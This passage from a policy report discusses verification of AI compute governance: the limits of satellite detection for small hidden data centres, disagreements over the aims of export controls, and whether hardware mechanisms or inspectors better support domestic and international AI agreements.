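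Hardware-enabled mechanisms don't help with hidden chips that lack them, and those chips are harder to find at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

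Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. That range includes the 29,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The strictest of the eight proposals would monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

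### Where the disagreements lie

Supporters and critics disagree about what export controls are for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that US policy increasingly depends on timely, detailed information, but that the government has not settled what the controls should achieve. If the aim is to stop particular uses, such as training frontier models, selling chips with reliable safeguards could replace a ban. If the aim is to limit China's total computing capacity, every chip sold there works against it, even one with safeguards. Location checks are useful for either aim because they help catch smugglers.

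Within one country, the dispute is about whether companies would lie to regulators and get away with it. A regulator can already demand records, question staff and inspect data centres. In MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work well. Aarne and Petrie see limited value in enforcing rules only on the chips in a developer's training centre, since a company willing to break the rules openly could use other chips. Privacy is a better argument for chip features here. Ammann and Dalrymple point out that a developer may have to hand its model to an outside auditor for testing. But a domestic regulator can protect trade secrets by law, so this is less of a problem than it would be between rival governments.

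Supporters of chip features assume that the United States and China would each trust a device more readily than the other side's inspectors. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* identifies the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments for monitoring. Guarantee processors would probably need inspectors too, at least at first, to check for tampering. The devices could still make an agreement easier to accept, because inspectors who only counted chips and checked seals would learn much less than inspectors who read a developer's code.

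Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, if governments want an agreement strongly enough. They also suggest that good verification could help bring about an agreement, as it has in the past. Aarne and Petrie expect major governments to adopt something like flexHEG only if they become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Governments convinced of this might also accept intrusive inspections, and would then have less need for such hardware.
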